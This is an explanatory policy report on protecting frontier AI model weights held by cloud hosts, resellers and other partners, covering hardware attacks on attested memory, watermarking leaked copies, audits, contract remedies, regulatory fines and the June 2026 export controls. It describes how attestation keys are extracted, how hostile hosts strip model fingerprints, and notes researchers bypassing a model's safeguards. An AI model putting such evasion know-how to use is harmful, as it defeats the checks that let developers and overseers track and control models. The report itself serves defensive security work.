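In October 2025, researchers disclosed TEE.fail, an attack on the protected memory of Intel and AMD servers, weeks after other researchers published similar work. The attacker fits a device between a server and its memory to watch the traffic. The parts cost less than $1,000 (The Hacker News, 2025). In some cases, the researchers extracted attestation-signing keys from fully updated machines. Someone with such a key can run an AI model without any protection and still pass the attestation check. Neither Intel nor AMD intends to issue a fix, according to SC Media. Sakurai (2026)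 explains in *TEE Anchor* that a real fix would require changes to the processor's encryption hardware.

These attacks need physical access to a machine, so protected memory remains useful against a network intruder or a logged-in administrator. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that users still have to trust the cloud provider to guard the machines.

Guards at the host aren't enough, because an attacker can use a different machine. Someone could buy a server, extract its signing key at home, then pose as the host and ask the developer's key service for the weights. Sakurai's remedy relies on the unique number in each processor. The host signs a certificate for every processor it operates, and the developer releases keys only to processors with a certificate. In a prototype, the extra check took about five milliseconds on Intel machines. A developer with few hosts could instead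 record the approved processor numbers in its inventory of copies.

Sakurai, who works for a confidential-computing company, assumes that attackers can't physically reach the host's machines. The certificate therefore doesn't settle the dispute over Claude's cloud hosts, because the critic was concerned about the host's own people. For a Tier 4 model, somebody still has to visit and check who can open a server and whether anyone has done so.

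### Tracing a leaked copy to one partner

A developer can hide a different mark in each partner's copy of a model and record who received which, so that it can tell which partner lost a leaked copy. Mistral's leaked model carried a watermark of this general kind. Researchers also call these marks fingerprints, but they are different from the file fingerprints used to check for tampering. A common type is a planted answer to a secret question, which lets the developer test a suspicious online service by asking it the question, without seeing its files.

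A thief may retrain or compress the model, and either could damage the mark. In *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, Liu, Shin and Wang (2026) tested a method for models made up of many small networks called experts. A router in these models selects a few experts for each token. The researchers train 64 small adjustments once and add 16 of them to each partner's copy. Each partner's code has 16 positions, with four possible adjustments for each, which allows about 4.3 billion codes. Secret phrases make the marked model choose particular experts, and those choices reveal the code. Adding the marks to a copy took 0.6 to 3.2 seconds on the two models they timed.

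The team tried this on five open models, marking 50 copies of each, and read every mark correctly when nobody had tampered with the copies. It then tried to damage the marks:

| Change to the model | Share of the code recovered from the choice of experts | Share recovered by comparing the weights with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning for 300 steps | At least 98% | Not reported |
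| Removing the least-used quarter of the experts | 69–77% | 100% |
| Compressing the marked weights to four bits | Little or no loss | 100% |

The developer could also identify copies through an online service that returned only text. It recovered the complete code in 234 of 240 trials, using 128 questions per copy. If several partners averaged their copies to blur the marks, the developer could use the standard version to identify every member of a group of 20 when there were 100 partners. With 10,000 partners, it could identify every member only in groups of up to five.

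These are the inventors' own results, on models with at most about 30 billion weights. The fine-tuning test used two examples per step, so it covered about 600 examples, far fewer than a determined thief could use. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026), which tests a different method, offers some support, since most of its marked models kept their marks after retraining on two public datasets. The marks in Liu and colleagues' test also reduced accuracy. The copies kept 96.9% of the original models' accuracy on average, but one model's score on a reading test fell from 45.7% to 38.3%, which a paying partner would notice.

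A mark survives ordinary changes to a model more easily than deliberate attempts to hide it. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, tested ten earlier schemes against a hostile host that has the weights and knows which scheme the developer uses, but not the secret questions. Every secret question failed to identify the model for eight of the schemes, and 94% and 65% failed for the other two. The models remained useful to ordinary customers. They didn't test Liu and colleagues' newer method, which might do better, but it would be unwise to assume so.

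Marks are thus most useful when the whole file turns up in public, because the developer can then examine the weights directly. They help much less against a thief who runs the model behind a website, and not at all against a spy who never lets outsiders use it. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that proving ownership of a model may also reveal the secret question used to test for the mark, which other dishonest hosts can then block, so each copy needs several such questions.

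A match shows which copy got out, but not who was responsible. An employee of the partner may have leaked it, or an intruder may have stolen it from the partner, a subcontractor, or the developer before delivery. The contract should therefore treat a match as grounds for an immediate investigation, not as proof that the partner broke its duties. Any copy held by a subcontractor should have its own mark.

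### Independent audits of frontier AI companies

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes that independent experts with access to confidential information should audit the companies that develop the most advanced models. It defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how confident an auditor can be in the findings. Its cost figures are loose estimates.

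| Level | Length | Rough cost | What the audit could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice |
| AAL-2 | Several months or more | $1 million or more | Problems in systems outside the sample, and lasting concealment |
| AAL-3 | Several years, continuously | Several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception, or compromised hardware |
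| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new ways of evading the checks |

They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They considered AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible at the time. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI companies and could gain business from the proposal, though they openly state what the cheaper audits would miss.

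The levels extend to partners only indirectly. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because a favourable finding about its main product can mislead if the audit misses a riskier system. Their examples include special versions for partners and weights transferred to a data centre that a customer controls. But the audited company is the developer, which can't give its auditor a right to enter a host's building if it has no such right itself. Partner contracts should therefore grant access to both the developer's staff and its auditor.

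Brundage and colleagues also suggest that if a company denies access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion. Applying this to a host would mean listing its copy of the weights as unverified in the findings on the developer, which would give the developer a reason to press for access or move the model.

### When the partner is much larger than the developer

A start-up that places its model on one of the largest cloud platforms is unlikely to win the right to inspect a data centre. The host has more bargaining power, and it also has practical and security reasons to refuse. If 1,000 customers each sent auditors for three days a year, about 12 teams would be on site every working day, and each visit would bring outsiders near other customers' secrets.

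Banks have had the same difficulty. Under the European Banking Authority's 2019 outsourcing guidelines, several banks can audit a shared supplier together, but they should not rely on certificates alone over time for important services. DORA also allows banks to commission a joint attack test of a shared supplier. Small AI developers could share audits in the same way. If 20 of them split a $1 million audit, each would pay $50,000. They could choose the auditor and have it test the outbound cap and the release of decryption keys, which general audits omit. The auditor would have to keep each developer's details from the others, since they compete.

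European banks can insist on auditing important services because the law requires their contracts to include that right. AI developers have no equivalent law, so although a joint audit makes it cheaper for a host to agree, the host can still refuse.

Carmakers rely on accredited assessors. Under TISAX, a scheme that the German car industry launched in 2017, a supplier hires one approved assessor and shares the result for up to three years with every carmaker that asks. This saves the supplier from repeated audits and gives small customers the same evidence as large ones. The weakness is that the supplier chooses and pays the assessor, who may be lenient to keep the client. For AI auditors, Brundage and colleagues propose accreditation by a body that can also withdraw it. They also propose that, at AAL-3 and above, someone other than the audited company pay the auditor.

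An accredited assessor also needs an agreed standard to assess against. In May 2026, Hurel and colleagues found no shared international standard for outside evaluators' access to frontier models. Until one exists, a small developer does best to rely on checks that need no visit. It can keep the master key, require attestation, give the host a marked copy and read the host's SOC 2 report carefully. If those checks are unavailable, it can choose another host or keep its most dangerous model on its own machines.

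### An audit plan for each kind of partner

Brundage and colleagues suggest basing how often something is checked on how fast it changes. Management and staff practice change slowly enough for a yearly or half-yearly review, while software settings need continuous monitoring. The plan below applies that idea to partners. The evaluator's checks draw on Hurel and colleagues, who call for a security assessment before access, session logs and credentials that expire automatically. The other intervals are judgements.

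| Partner | Before access | Continuously | At fixed intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud host of a dangerous model (Tier 4) | On-site audit and attack test | Attestation at every start; shared logs | Inventory check monthly; attack test and on-site audit yearly |
| Inference company or fine-tuning firm (Tier 3) | SOC 2 Type 2 report, with a check of its scope | Shared logs | Inventory check quarterly; new report and attack test yearly; on-site audit every two years |
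| Customer with an on-premises copy (Tier 2) | Questionnaire with evidence; video inspection of settings | Shared access logs | Inventory check every six months; inspection yearly |
| Reseller or gateway (Tiers 2 and 3) | Questionnaire with evidence; timed cut-off test | Usage logs by customer | Cut-off test quarterly; outside test of the key vault yearly in Tier 3 |
| Outside evaluator | Security assessment | Session logs | Check for unused accounts monthly; proof of deletion after each project; new assessment yearly |
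| Contractor without weights or keys | Questionnaire | None | New questionnaire every two years |

An evaluator that receives a copy of the weights should also pass the checks for a weight-holding partner in the same tier. Any partner needs a fresh check after a breach, a change of cloud supplier or owner, or the arrival of a much more capable model. The developer should announce the yearly visit but not every inventory check, since a partner with three weeks' notice can delete a forgotten backup and restore it afterwards. The contract also has to state what happens after a failed check, or the partner can keep failing with little consequence.

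## Enforcing the duties

A partner that fails an inspection or hides a breach should lose more than it gained by doing so. For most partners, only a contract can impose that loss today, because public authorities have few powers over a company that only hosts, resells or adapts a model. Contracts work well against a partner that has money, depends on the developer and is subject to the same courts, but many partners don't meet all three conditions.

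### Remedies in the contract

A developer can suspend access by withholding updates and keys, including decryption keys, until the partner has fixed the problem. Termination ends the relationship and obliges the partner to delete its copies. Under an indemnity, the partner promises to cover the developer's losses, including those from outsiders' claims. Agreed damages set in advance what the partner owes for a particular failure, so the developer doesn't have to prove what a stolen model was worth. The contract can also require the partner to carry insurance.

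| Remedy | Reseller with no assets | Host the developer can't do without | Firm in another jurisdiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension | Stops the keys, but the owner can return under a new name | Cuts off the developer's own customers | Stops the keys, but not a copy of the weights |
| Termination | Ends the risk without repaying the loss | May hurt the developer more than the host | The firm may ignore the duty to delete |
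| Indemnity | There is nothing to collect | The host agrees only to a low limit | Local courts may not enforce a foreign judgment |
| Agreed damages | There is nothing to collect | The host agrees only to a small sum | A local court may reduce the sum |
| Insurance | Pays only up to the limit, and not for excluded losses | The limit is small beside the value of a frontier model | The developer may have to pursue a foreign insurer |

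A developer can protect itself against a reseller with no assets by requiring a deposit or bank guarantee. If the reseller's customers can together spend $100,000 a day, $300,000 covers a theft that lasts a three-day weekend. Insurance is less certain. Cyber policies often exclude the value of stolen intellectual property, and since 2023 the Lloyd's market in London has required many of them to exclude certain state-backed attacks. An insurer may also try to cancel a policy if the customer misdescribed its security, as the American insurer Travelers did in 2022 in a dispute over login checks.

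A developer has more trouble disciplining a host it cannot easily replace. If it earns $500 million a year through one cloud platform, it would lose about $1.4 million for each day it suspended the service, and the host knows this. Threatening to withhold the next model is more believable, because the developer would keep its current income while the host's customers began looking for other providers. The developer can also keep a second host ready, though that creates another copy of the model to protect.

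Contracts with foreign partners should send disputes to arbitration. Most countries, including China, have signed the 1958 New York Convention, which obliges their courts to enforce foreign arbitration awards with few exceptions. No similarly broad treaty covers court judgments. But an award comes months or years after a theft of model weights and can't undo it. If the developer doubts that it could enforce a contract in some country, it should give partners there only API access and keep the weights in its own country.

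Agreed damages are also not always enforceable. American courts generally refuse to enforce a sum that punishes the partner instead of estimating the developer's loss. English courts have been more flexible since a 2015 UK Supreme Court decision, but they still reject a sum out of all proportion to the interest it protects. These rules limit what a contract can do about partners that hide a breach.

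### When hiding a breach pays

Suppose that telling the developer about a breach costs a partner an amount D in compensation, investigation and lost business. If the partner stays silent, someone finds out anyway with probability p. The partner then pays D plus an extra penalty F for having hidden it. On average, silence costs p × (D + F), so it is the cheaper choice unless

F > D × (1 − p) / p

If D is $2 million and p, the chance of discovery, is 0.2, the extra penalty has to exceed $8 million. If p is only 0.05, as it might be when someone quietly copies model weights, the figure rises to $38 million. A court could easily regard either sum as a punishment and refuse to enforce it.

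The developer can instead change the other numbers. Audits make discovery more likely, as does protecting employees who report a breach. Leniency makes disclosure cheaper. In the example below, the developer gives up $1 million of its own claim if the partner reports on time. The probabilities are invented.

| Measures in place | Cost of prompt disclosure | Chance of discovery | Extra penalty needed |
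|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2 million | 20% | $8 million |
| Audits | $2 million | 40% | $3 million |
| Audits and protected whistleblowers | $2 million | 50% | $2 million |
| Leniency alone | $1 million | 20% | $3 million |
| All of these | $1 million | 50% | None, as both choices cost the same |

Leniency is probably the cheapest of these measures, but it has limits. The developer can forgive what the partner owes it, but can't stop the partner from losing customers. If it forgave everything, the partner would have less reason to prevent breaches. The model notice clause suggested earlier leaves the partner fully liable for the breach itself, so a developer that wants to offer leniency has to add a reduction in liability. A neater method is to limit the partner's liability for breaches it reports on time and remove the limit for breaches it hides. The developer would then recover only its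 actual losses, so the clause is less likely to count as a penalty.

To protect whistleblowers, the contract can bar the partner from dismissing staff who report a breach to the developer or using confidentiality agreements against them. The developer can also offer a reward for reporting. One engineer who knows about a breach may raise the chance that it is detected more than a yearly audit does.

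A penalty doesn't work if the partner can't pay it. For example, a reseller with $1 million in assets would lose everything by disclosing a breach that costs $2 million. If it stayed silent, it would run a 20% risk of losing that $1 million, an average cost of $200,000. A larger penalty wouldn't change this choice, because the reseller can't lose more than it has. Disclosure becomes the better choice only if leniency or insurance brings its cost below $200,000.

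The formula also assumes that a company decides rationally and knows its chances. In practice a few managers decide, and they may care more about their own jobs than about the company. In 2016 hackers stole data on 57 million Uber riders and drivers. Uber paid them $100,000 and told the public only a year later. It settled with the American states for $148 million in 2018, and in 2022 a jury convicted its former security chief of obstructing an investigation and concealing a crime. Personal liability can deter managers when a fine on the company would not, but a commercial contract can't make prison a penalty for breach.

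### RAND's comparison of compliance regimes

Other industries have schemes meant to make companies take security more seriously than the profit motive alone would. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), another RAND study, compares American schemes and draws lessons for AI developers. The study refers to seven regimes. Its overview also lists FedRAMP, the US government's cloud scheme, but its detailed comparison omits it.

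| Regime | Who runs it | How it puts pressure on companies |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical plants (CFATS) | The cybersecurity agency CISA | Required security plans that met 18 performance standards, until its legal authority expired in 2023 |
| Electricity grid (NERC CIP) | An industry body and a federal regulator | Mandatory standards, with penalties |
| Nuclear power | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | A licence the regulator can suspend or revoke |
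| Classified contracts (NISP) | A Pentagon security agency | Loss of clearance, and criminal charges for deliberate mishandling |
| Pentagon contractors (DFARS clause) | Defense Department | Security terms in each contract |
| Health records (HIPAA) | Health department | Fines, a public list of breaches, and prison in the worst cases |
| Payment cards (PCI DSS) | An industry council | Security requirements for everyone in the card system |

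The electric grid and payment card networks most resemble a chain of AI hosts and resellers. In both, one careless member could harm all the others, and the industry set up its own scheme before any government required one.

Mitch and colleagues conclude that a regime needs four elements, including a leading body with enough legal power, staff and expertise. The grid's industry body ran a voluntary scheme for years, but some companies didn't fully follow it, and in 2005 Congress gave the body power to penalise them. HIPAA covers more than a million organisations, but at one point the health department had only 60 investigators to enforce it, or about one for every 17,000 organisations. FedRAMP has had such long delays that some agencies used cloud services it hadn't approved.

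The regime also needs clear security requirements. Detailed rules, such as "cap outbound traffic at 0.8 megabits a second" for a model host, are easier to follow and enforce, but they can turn security into box-ticking. Requirements that specify only the result, such as "make a theft take at least 30 days", suit a wider range of companies, but somebody competent has to review each company's plan.

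The record is clearest on verification, where self-assessment alone failed repeatedly. When the Pentagon audited a sample of contractors in 2019, it found missing login protections and badly managed software flaws at companies that had vouched for their own compliance. Outside checks can fail too. Independent tests of the scanning tools used in payment card security certification found that some missed known weaknesses, so companies with serious flaws received certificates.

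Regulators can enforce these duties by fining a company, withdrawing its licence or contract, or publicising its failure. They usually give the company a deadline to fix the problem and save punishment for serious, repeated or wilful failures. This is sensible when a company lacks a security control, but less so when it has hidden a breach, because a later fix can't make up for the weeks in which others could have protected themselves.

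The study acknowledges that it can't show which regime protects best, because little public data exists on how secure the regulated companies are. Most of its evidence is about whether companies comply. It also rests on 17 interviews, few of them with current employees of AI companies.

### Four options for AI

Mitch and colleagues sketch three regimes for AI developers and a fourth option with no regime. The ratings below are theirs. The last column is our addition and applies each option to partners, whom the study mostly leaves out.

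| Option | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry | How it could reach partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by the government | High | High | Heavy | Through the developer's security plan, unless the law also covers whoever stores the weights |
| Authorisation for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium | Through the cloud platform that serves the agency |
| Industry certification | Medium to low | Medium to low | Light to moderate | Members could supply weights only to certified hosts |
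| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Light | Through contracts alone |

Under the first option, Congress would give an institute in the Commerce Department power over developers. The strictest tier would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers would have to report significant incidents, such as unauthorised access or theft of data, within 72 hours. The institute could inspect them, order repairs within 30 or 90 days, impose fines and halt the training of new models.

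The suggested fines start at $100,000 to $500,000 for moderate violations, which include late incident reports. If disclosure costs $2 million and the chance of discovery is 20%, deterring concealment would take a fine of $8 million, 16 times the top of that range. A regulator might treat deliberate concealment as a critical violation, for which fines start at $10 million. But the study also suggests capping a company's total fines at a share of revenue, such as 2%, so only companies with revenue above $400 million could be fined more than $8 million. The fines would also apply only after a company had failed to carry out its repair plan. Fines meant to stop concealment should not depend on that condition.

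This option would barely affect hosts. Its tiers depend on how much computing power a developer used in training, and a host may not have trained a model. Developers in the top two tiers would have to examine their suppliers for weaknesses, so their security plans would cover hosts, but the regulator could fine only the developer. The simplest fix would be to give anyone who stores the weights of a top-tier model the same duties as the company that trained it.

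The second option would work through government purchasing. An accredited assessor would examine the developer, and the authorisation would last for a set period, such as two years. The least sensitive government work would require RAND's SL1 to SL3, and work with secret data would require SL5. At present, federal agencies can use models such as Claude through approved clouds even if the developer doesn't apply the full controls to its internal development systems. This option would close that gap, but the host's commercial copy of the same weights could still be outside the approved service.

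Industry certification could hold partners to a common standard effectively if developers agreed to supply models only to certified hosts, much as card networks require shops to meet their security standard. An industry consortium would write the rules, accredit auditors and publish a list of certified companies. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft both develop and host models, so they would help write the rules for their own data centres. An agreement among competing developers to refuse certain hosts could also break competition law. A consortium that relies on voluntary membership has a reason to keep its standards lenient.

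The fourth option is cooperation, in which the government would share intelligence about attackers, help screen staff and test companies' defences. Government tests can last longer than commercial ones, which typically take two or three months. In one test, CISA spent about eight months attacking a federal agency's network. Hosts need such tests as much as developers do, so the government should offer them to both. But cuts in early 2025 reduced CISA's testing staff, and hosts would not have to accept the offer or fix the weaknesses the testers found.

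The choice depends mainly on how dangerous one thinks stolen models would be. If the worst outcome is a commercial loss, the lighter options are adequate. If a stolen model could help someone kill many people, only the first option gives a public authority enough power, and that option would have to be extended to cover hosts.

### Fines in Europe and the American states

Existing European fines can be very large, but they apply only when a company violates a duty in the relevant law, and hardly any of those duties require a host to tell a developer about stolen weights. Except under DORA, the maximum fine is a fixed sum or a percentage of turnover, whichever is higher.

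| Law | Whom it can fine | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, general-purpose models | The model's provider, usually its developer | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| GDPR, breach notice | Controllers and processors of personal data | €10 million or 2% |
| NIS2 | Large cloud companies, among others | At least €10 million or 2%, depending on the country |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of digital products | €15 million or 2.5% |
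| DORA | Technology suppliers critical to finance | 1% of average daily turnover for each day of refusal, for up to six months |

The European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since August 2026. The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to adequately protect the models and their physical infrastructure. If a model is stolen because its host was careless, the Commission could therefore fine the developer, which would have to recover the money from the host under their contract. Some countries don't let companies pass on fines, so the developer shouldn't rely on an indemnity to cover one.

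Under the GDPR, an authority can fine a processor that doesn't notify its controller of a breach, but a developer is rarely the controller of the data its host handles. The daily penalty payments under DORA are meant to make a supplier cooperate with its supervisor. Over the full six months, they add up to about half a percent of yearly turnover, which is a significant sum for a large cloud company.

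American state laws set much smaller fines. California can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large frontier developer. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. If the chance of discovery is 20%, a $1 million fine makes disclosure less expensive than concealment only when disclosure costs less than $250,000. A developer that has lost a frontier model would expect disclosure to cost far more. California also protects certain employees of frontier developers who report serious dangers, but that law does not cover an engineer at a company that only hosts the model.

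### False-claims cases against contractors

The most active enforcement of partners' security in the United States is under the False Claims Act, a law against fraud. A company that knowingly makes a false claim for government money can owe three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each claim. A contractor that invoices the government while knowing it lacks the security it promised may be making such claims. Private individuals can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the proceeds.

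| Contractor | Settlement | Payment | What started the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace | November 2026 | $13 million | A lawsuit by their former security director |
| Johnson Controls | November 2026 | $5 million | Two whistleblowers' lawsuits |
| MORSECORP | March 2025 | $4.6 million | A whistleblower |
| Georgia Tech's research corporation | September 2025 | $875,000 | A lawsuit by two former security employees |
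| LOGZONE | June 2026 | $507,144 | A government audit |

Crowell & Moring's *Two New FCA Cybersecurity Settlements Highlight The Importance Of Mastering The Basics* (2026) gives the figures for ILC and Johnson Controls. The MORSECORP figure comes from Mayer Brown (2026), and the Georgia Tech figure from Mondaq's *From Yellow Jackets To Red Flags*. Honeywell Aerospace also agreed in September 2026 to pay about $2 million, according to Shumaker's *DOJ's $2 Million Honeywell Settlement*. These are settlements, so no court has ruled on most of the allegations.

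Whistleblowers started 11 of the 17 cases settled since the Justice Department began its cyber-fraud initiative in 2021, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Secures $13 Million From DoD Contractor In Largest Cybersecurity FCA Resolution* (2026). ILC's former security director, who says he first raised his concerns inside the company, will receive $2.35 million, about 18% of the payment. The two Georgia Tech employees shared 23% of the payment in their case. A developer could likewise offer a share of whatever it recovers to a partner's employees who report violations.

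Audits can catch inaccurate self-assessments even when no whistleblower comes forward, as happened with LOGZONE, a small logistics company. It gave itself a perfect score of 110 for the Pentagon's security requirements, but government assessors later scored it at −170, as Mondaq's *Logged Out* recounts. The company had received about $682,000 under its two Navy contracts and paid back roughly three-quarters of that. The Department of Justice's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144* describes the company's failure to meet the requirements as knowing.

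The government doesn't need to show that anyone stole anything. Legal 500 notes that the allegations against ILC identify no particular attack or breach. According to Steptoe's *The Cost Of Cyber Noncompliance* (2026), the cloud supplier that ILC allegedly failed to check should have met requirements for reporting incidents and preserving evidence. A developer would want a host's cloud supplier to meet similar requirements.

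Liability can also extend to a contractor's suppliers and to the buyer of its business. Swiss Automation, which made parts for companies that held government contracts, settled allegations that its poor security had led to false claims for payment. According to Mondaq, the quality-control manager who brought the case will receive $65,000. Mayer Brown describes a case in which the buyer of a contractor's cybersecurity business took on liability for the contractor's earlier failures, so a partner's owners can't always escape liability by selling the company. But the law has limits here too. ILC's whistleblower also sued ILC's former private-equity owner, its later buyer and a security assessor that had worked for it, but has since dropped those claims.

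The penalties are modest by the concealment formula. ILC and LOGZONE each paid twice the amount that their settlements identify as restitution. If a contractor's gain from cheating equals the restitution, paying double deters cheating only if the chance of discovery is above 50%. Paying triple would lower that threshold to about 33%. Legal fees and lost contracts also deter cheating, but their effect is hard to measure.

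The government must also show that the security failure mattered to its decision to pay. The National Law Review's *A Growing Trend* (2026) reports that the Justice Department recovered more than $50 million in cybersecurity cases in 2025, but says it is unsettled how often security terms will meet this test. A security term would meet it more easily in a contract to guard secret designs than in one to supply furniture.

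The main limit on false-claims liability for AI partners is that government money must be involved. A host that stores weights only for private customers isn't exposed to this liability, however careless it is. Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security* predicts that the security rules Congress ordered under section 1513 will apply far down the Pentagon's supply chain and become a major focus of false-claims cases. If so, a host that sells AI to the Pentagon could owe damages for a false statement about how it protects a model.

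### The export controls of June 2026

In June 2026 the US government took a much less targeted step and issued an order that cut off access to two models. Anthropic had released the models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos has fewer and went only to selected partners. Researchers at Amazon, which hosts Claude, found a way around Fable's safeguards and got Fable to identify software flaws, and their report reached the government.

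At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to obtain a licence before letting any foreign national use either model, including its own employees in the United States. The letter threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it was shutting off both models for everyone to ensure it complied. It later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

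On 26 June the department let certain trusted partners use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic announced that Fable would return to its own services on 1 July and to Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's platforms as quickly as possible. The company had built a filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It maintains that the technique never exposed any dangerous ability, because weaker models could find the same flaws.

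The order treated online access to a model as an export, which the Commerce Department had never done before, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. Companies had relied on three department opinions, from 2009 to 2014, that remote use of software isn't an export. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought the department lacked it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, argues that export controls fit poorly when the model stays in the country and only its abilities are available abroad, through cloud services and other companies' products.

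The episode is a poor precedent for punishing a careless partner, since no partner had lost anything. It does show how quickly a government can stop a model that the developer still controls, though the same letter would not have stopped a stolen copy. It also shows what can happen when companies don't know their customers well enough. An order aimed at foreign nationals cut off every American customer for more than two weeks, because neither Anthropic nor anyone else could separate the two groups in time.

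Partner contracts should let the developer suspend service immediately when a government orders it, state whether customers get refunds, and require resellers to be able to block one group of users without blocking the rest. Even a reseller with good identity checks might know only a customer's company and country, so it couldn't apply a rule about each employee's nationality.

### Mandatory rules, contracts or licences

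The best reason for mandatory rules is that private contracts don't account for the public's losses. A law can also impose penalties large enough to make hiding a breach unprofitable, whereas courts may refuse to enforce penalties that large in a contract. Mandatory rules also prevent careless hosts from undercutting hosts that take security seriously.

One objection to these duties is that regulators often can't keep their rules up to date. The cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants went unrevised for more than a decade, and Congress then let the scheme lapse. A small regulator with a long list of required controls could easily fall behind in the same way in AI, where controls go out of date much faster. The objection is weaker against a short rule requiring anyone who holds a dangerous model's weights to report a suspected theft to the developer and to a public authority. Few companies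 hold such weights, and the rule wouldn't need rewriting each time a new chip came out.

Supporters of relying on contracts alone can point out that developers know their models and have a strong interest in protecting them. Developers can add new terms with each model, years before a legislature could act. A developer whose models are in high demand can insist on strict terms, as payment card networks do, and can cut off a bad reseller the same day.

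However, a developer and a host may both prefer silence after a theft. Suppose a host reports a stolen model to the developer within the hour, as its contract requires. The developer may still keep the theft quiet to avoid alarming customers and investors, and perhaps to avoid a government's questions about its next release. Even a well-drafted contract gives the public no right to be told. A small developer with a much larger host has a different problem, since it can't get the host to agree to such reporting terms.

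Licensing resellers would address the greatest weakness of contracts, which is that a reseller may have no assets to pay damages. A public authority would license companies that resell access to models, on condition that they check their business customers, keep usage logs and post a bond to cover losses. Most American states already require companies that transfer money to hold a licence and post a bond. Licensing would also stop a reseller banned by one developer from moving to another, because a reseller that lost its licence would lose access to every developer's models.

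The companies that do the most harm, such as those that sell stolen access or run thousands of accounts under false names, wouldn't apply for a licence. Only honest resellers would bear the cost of compliance. If that were $50,000 a year, a reseller with 200 customers would have to recover $250 from each, and one with 20 would have to recover $2,500. Resellers are also hard to define, because almost any app built on a model gives its users some access to it.

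A licensing authority could also favour some companies over others. In June 2026 the trusted partners had to wait for the government to approve them by name, and the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small number of approved partners. OpenAI said it didn't believe such a process "should become the long-term default" (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). A licence would need published criteria and a right of appeal to avoid the same complaint.

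A licence is easier to justify if it covers only gateways that store many companies' keys and resellers of models with reduced safeguards. One failure at these services can do the most damage, and a bond is small compared with the possible loss. Other resellers could stay under contract, with spending caps and deposits. Developers would still have to find unlicensed services themselves.
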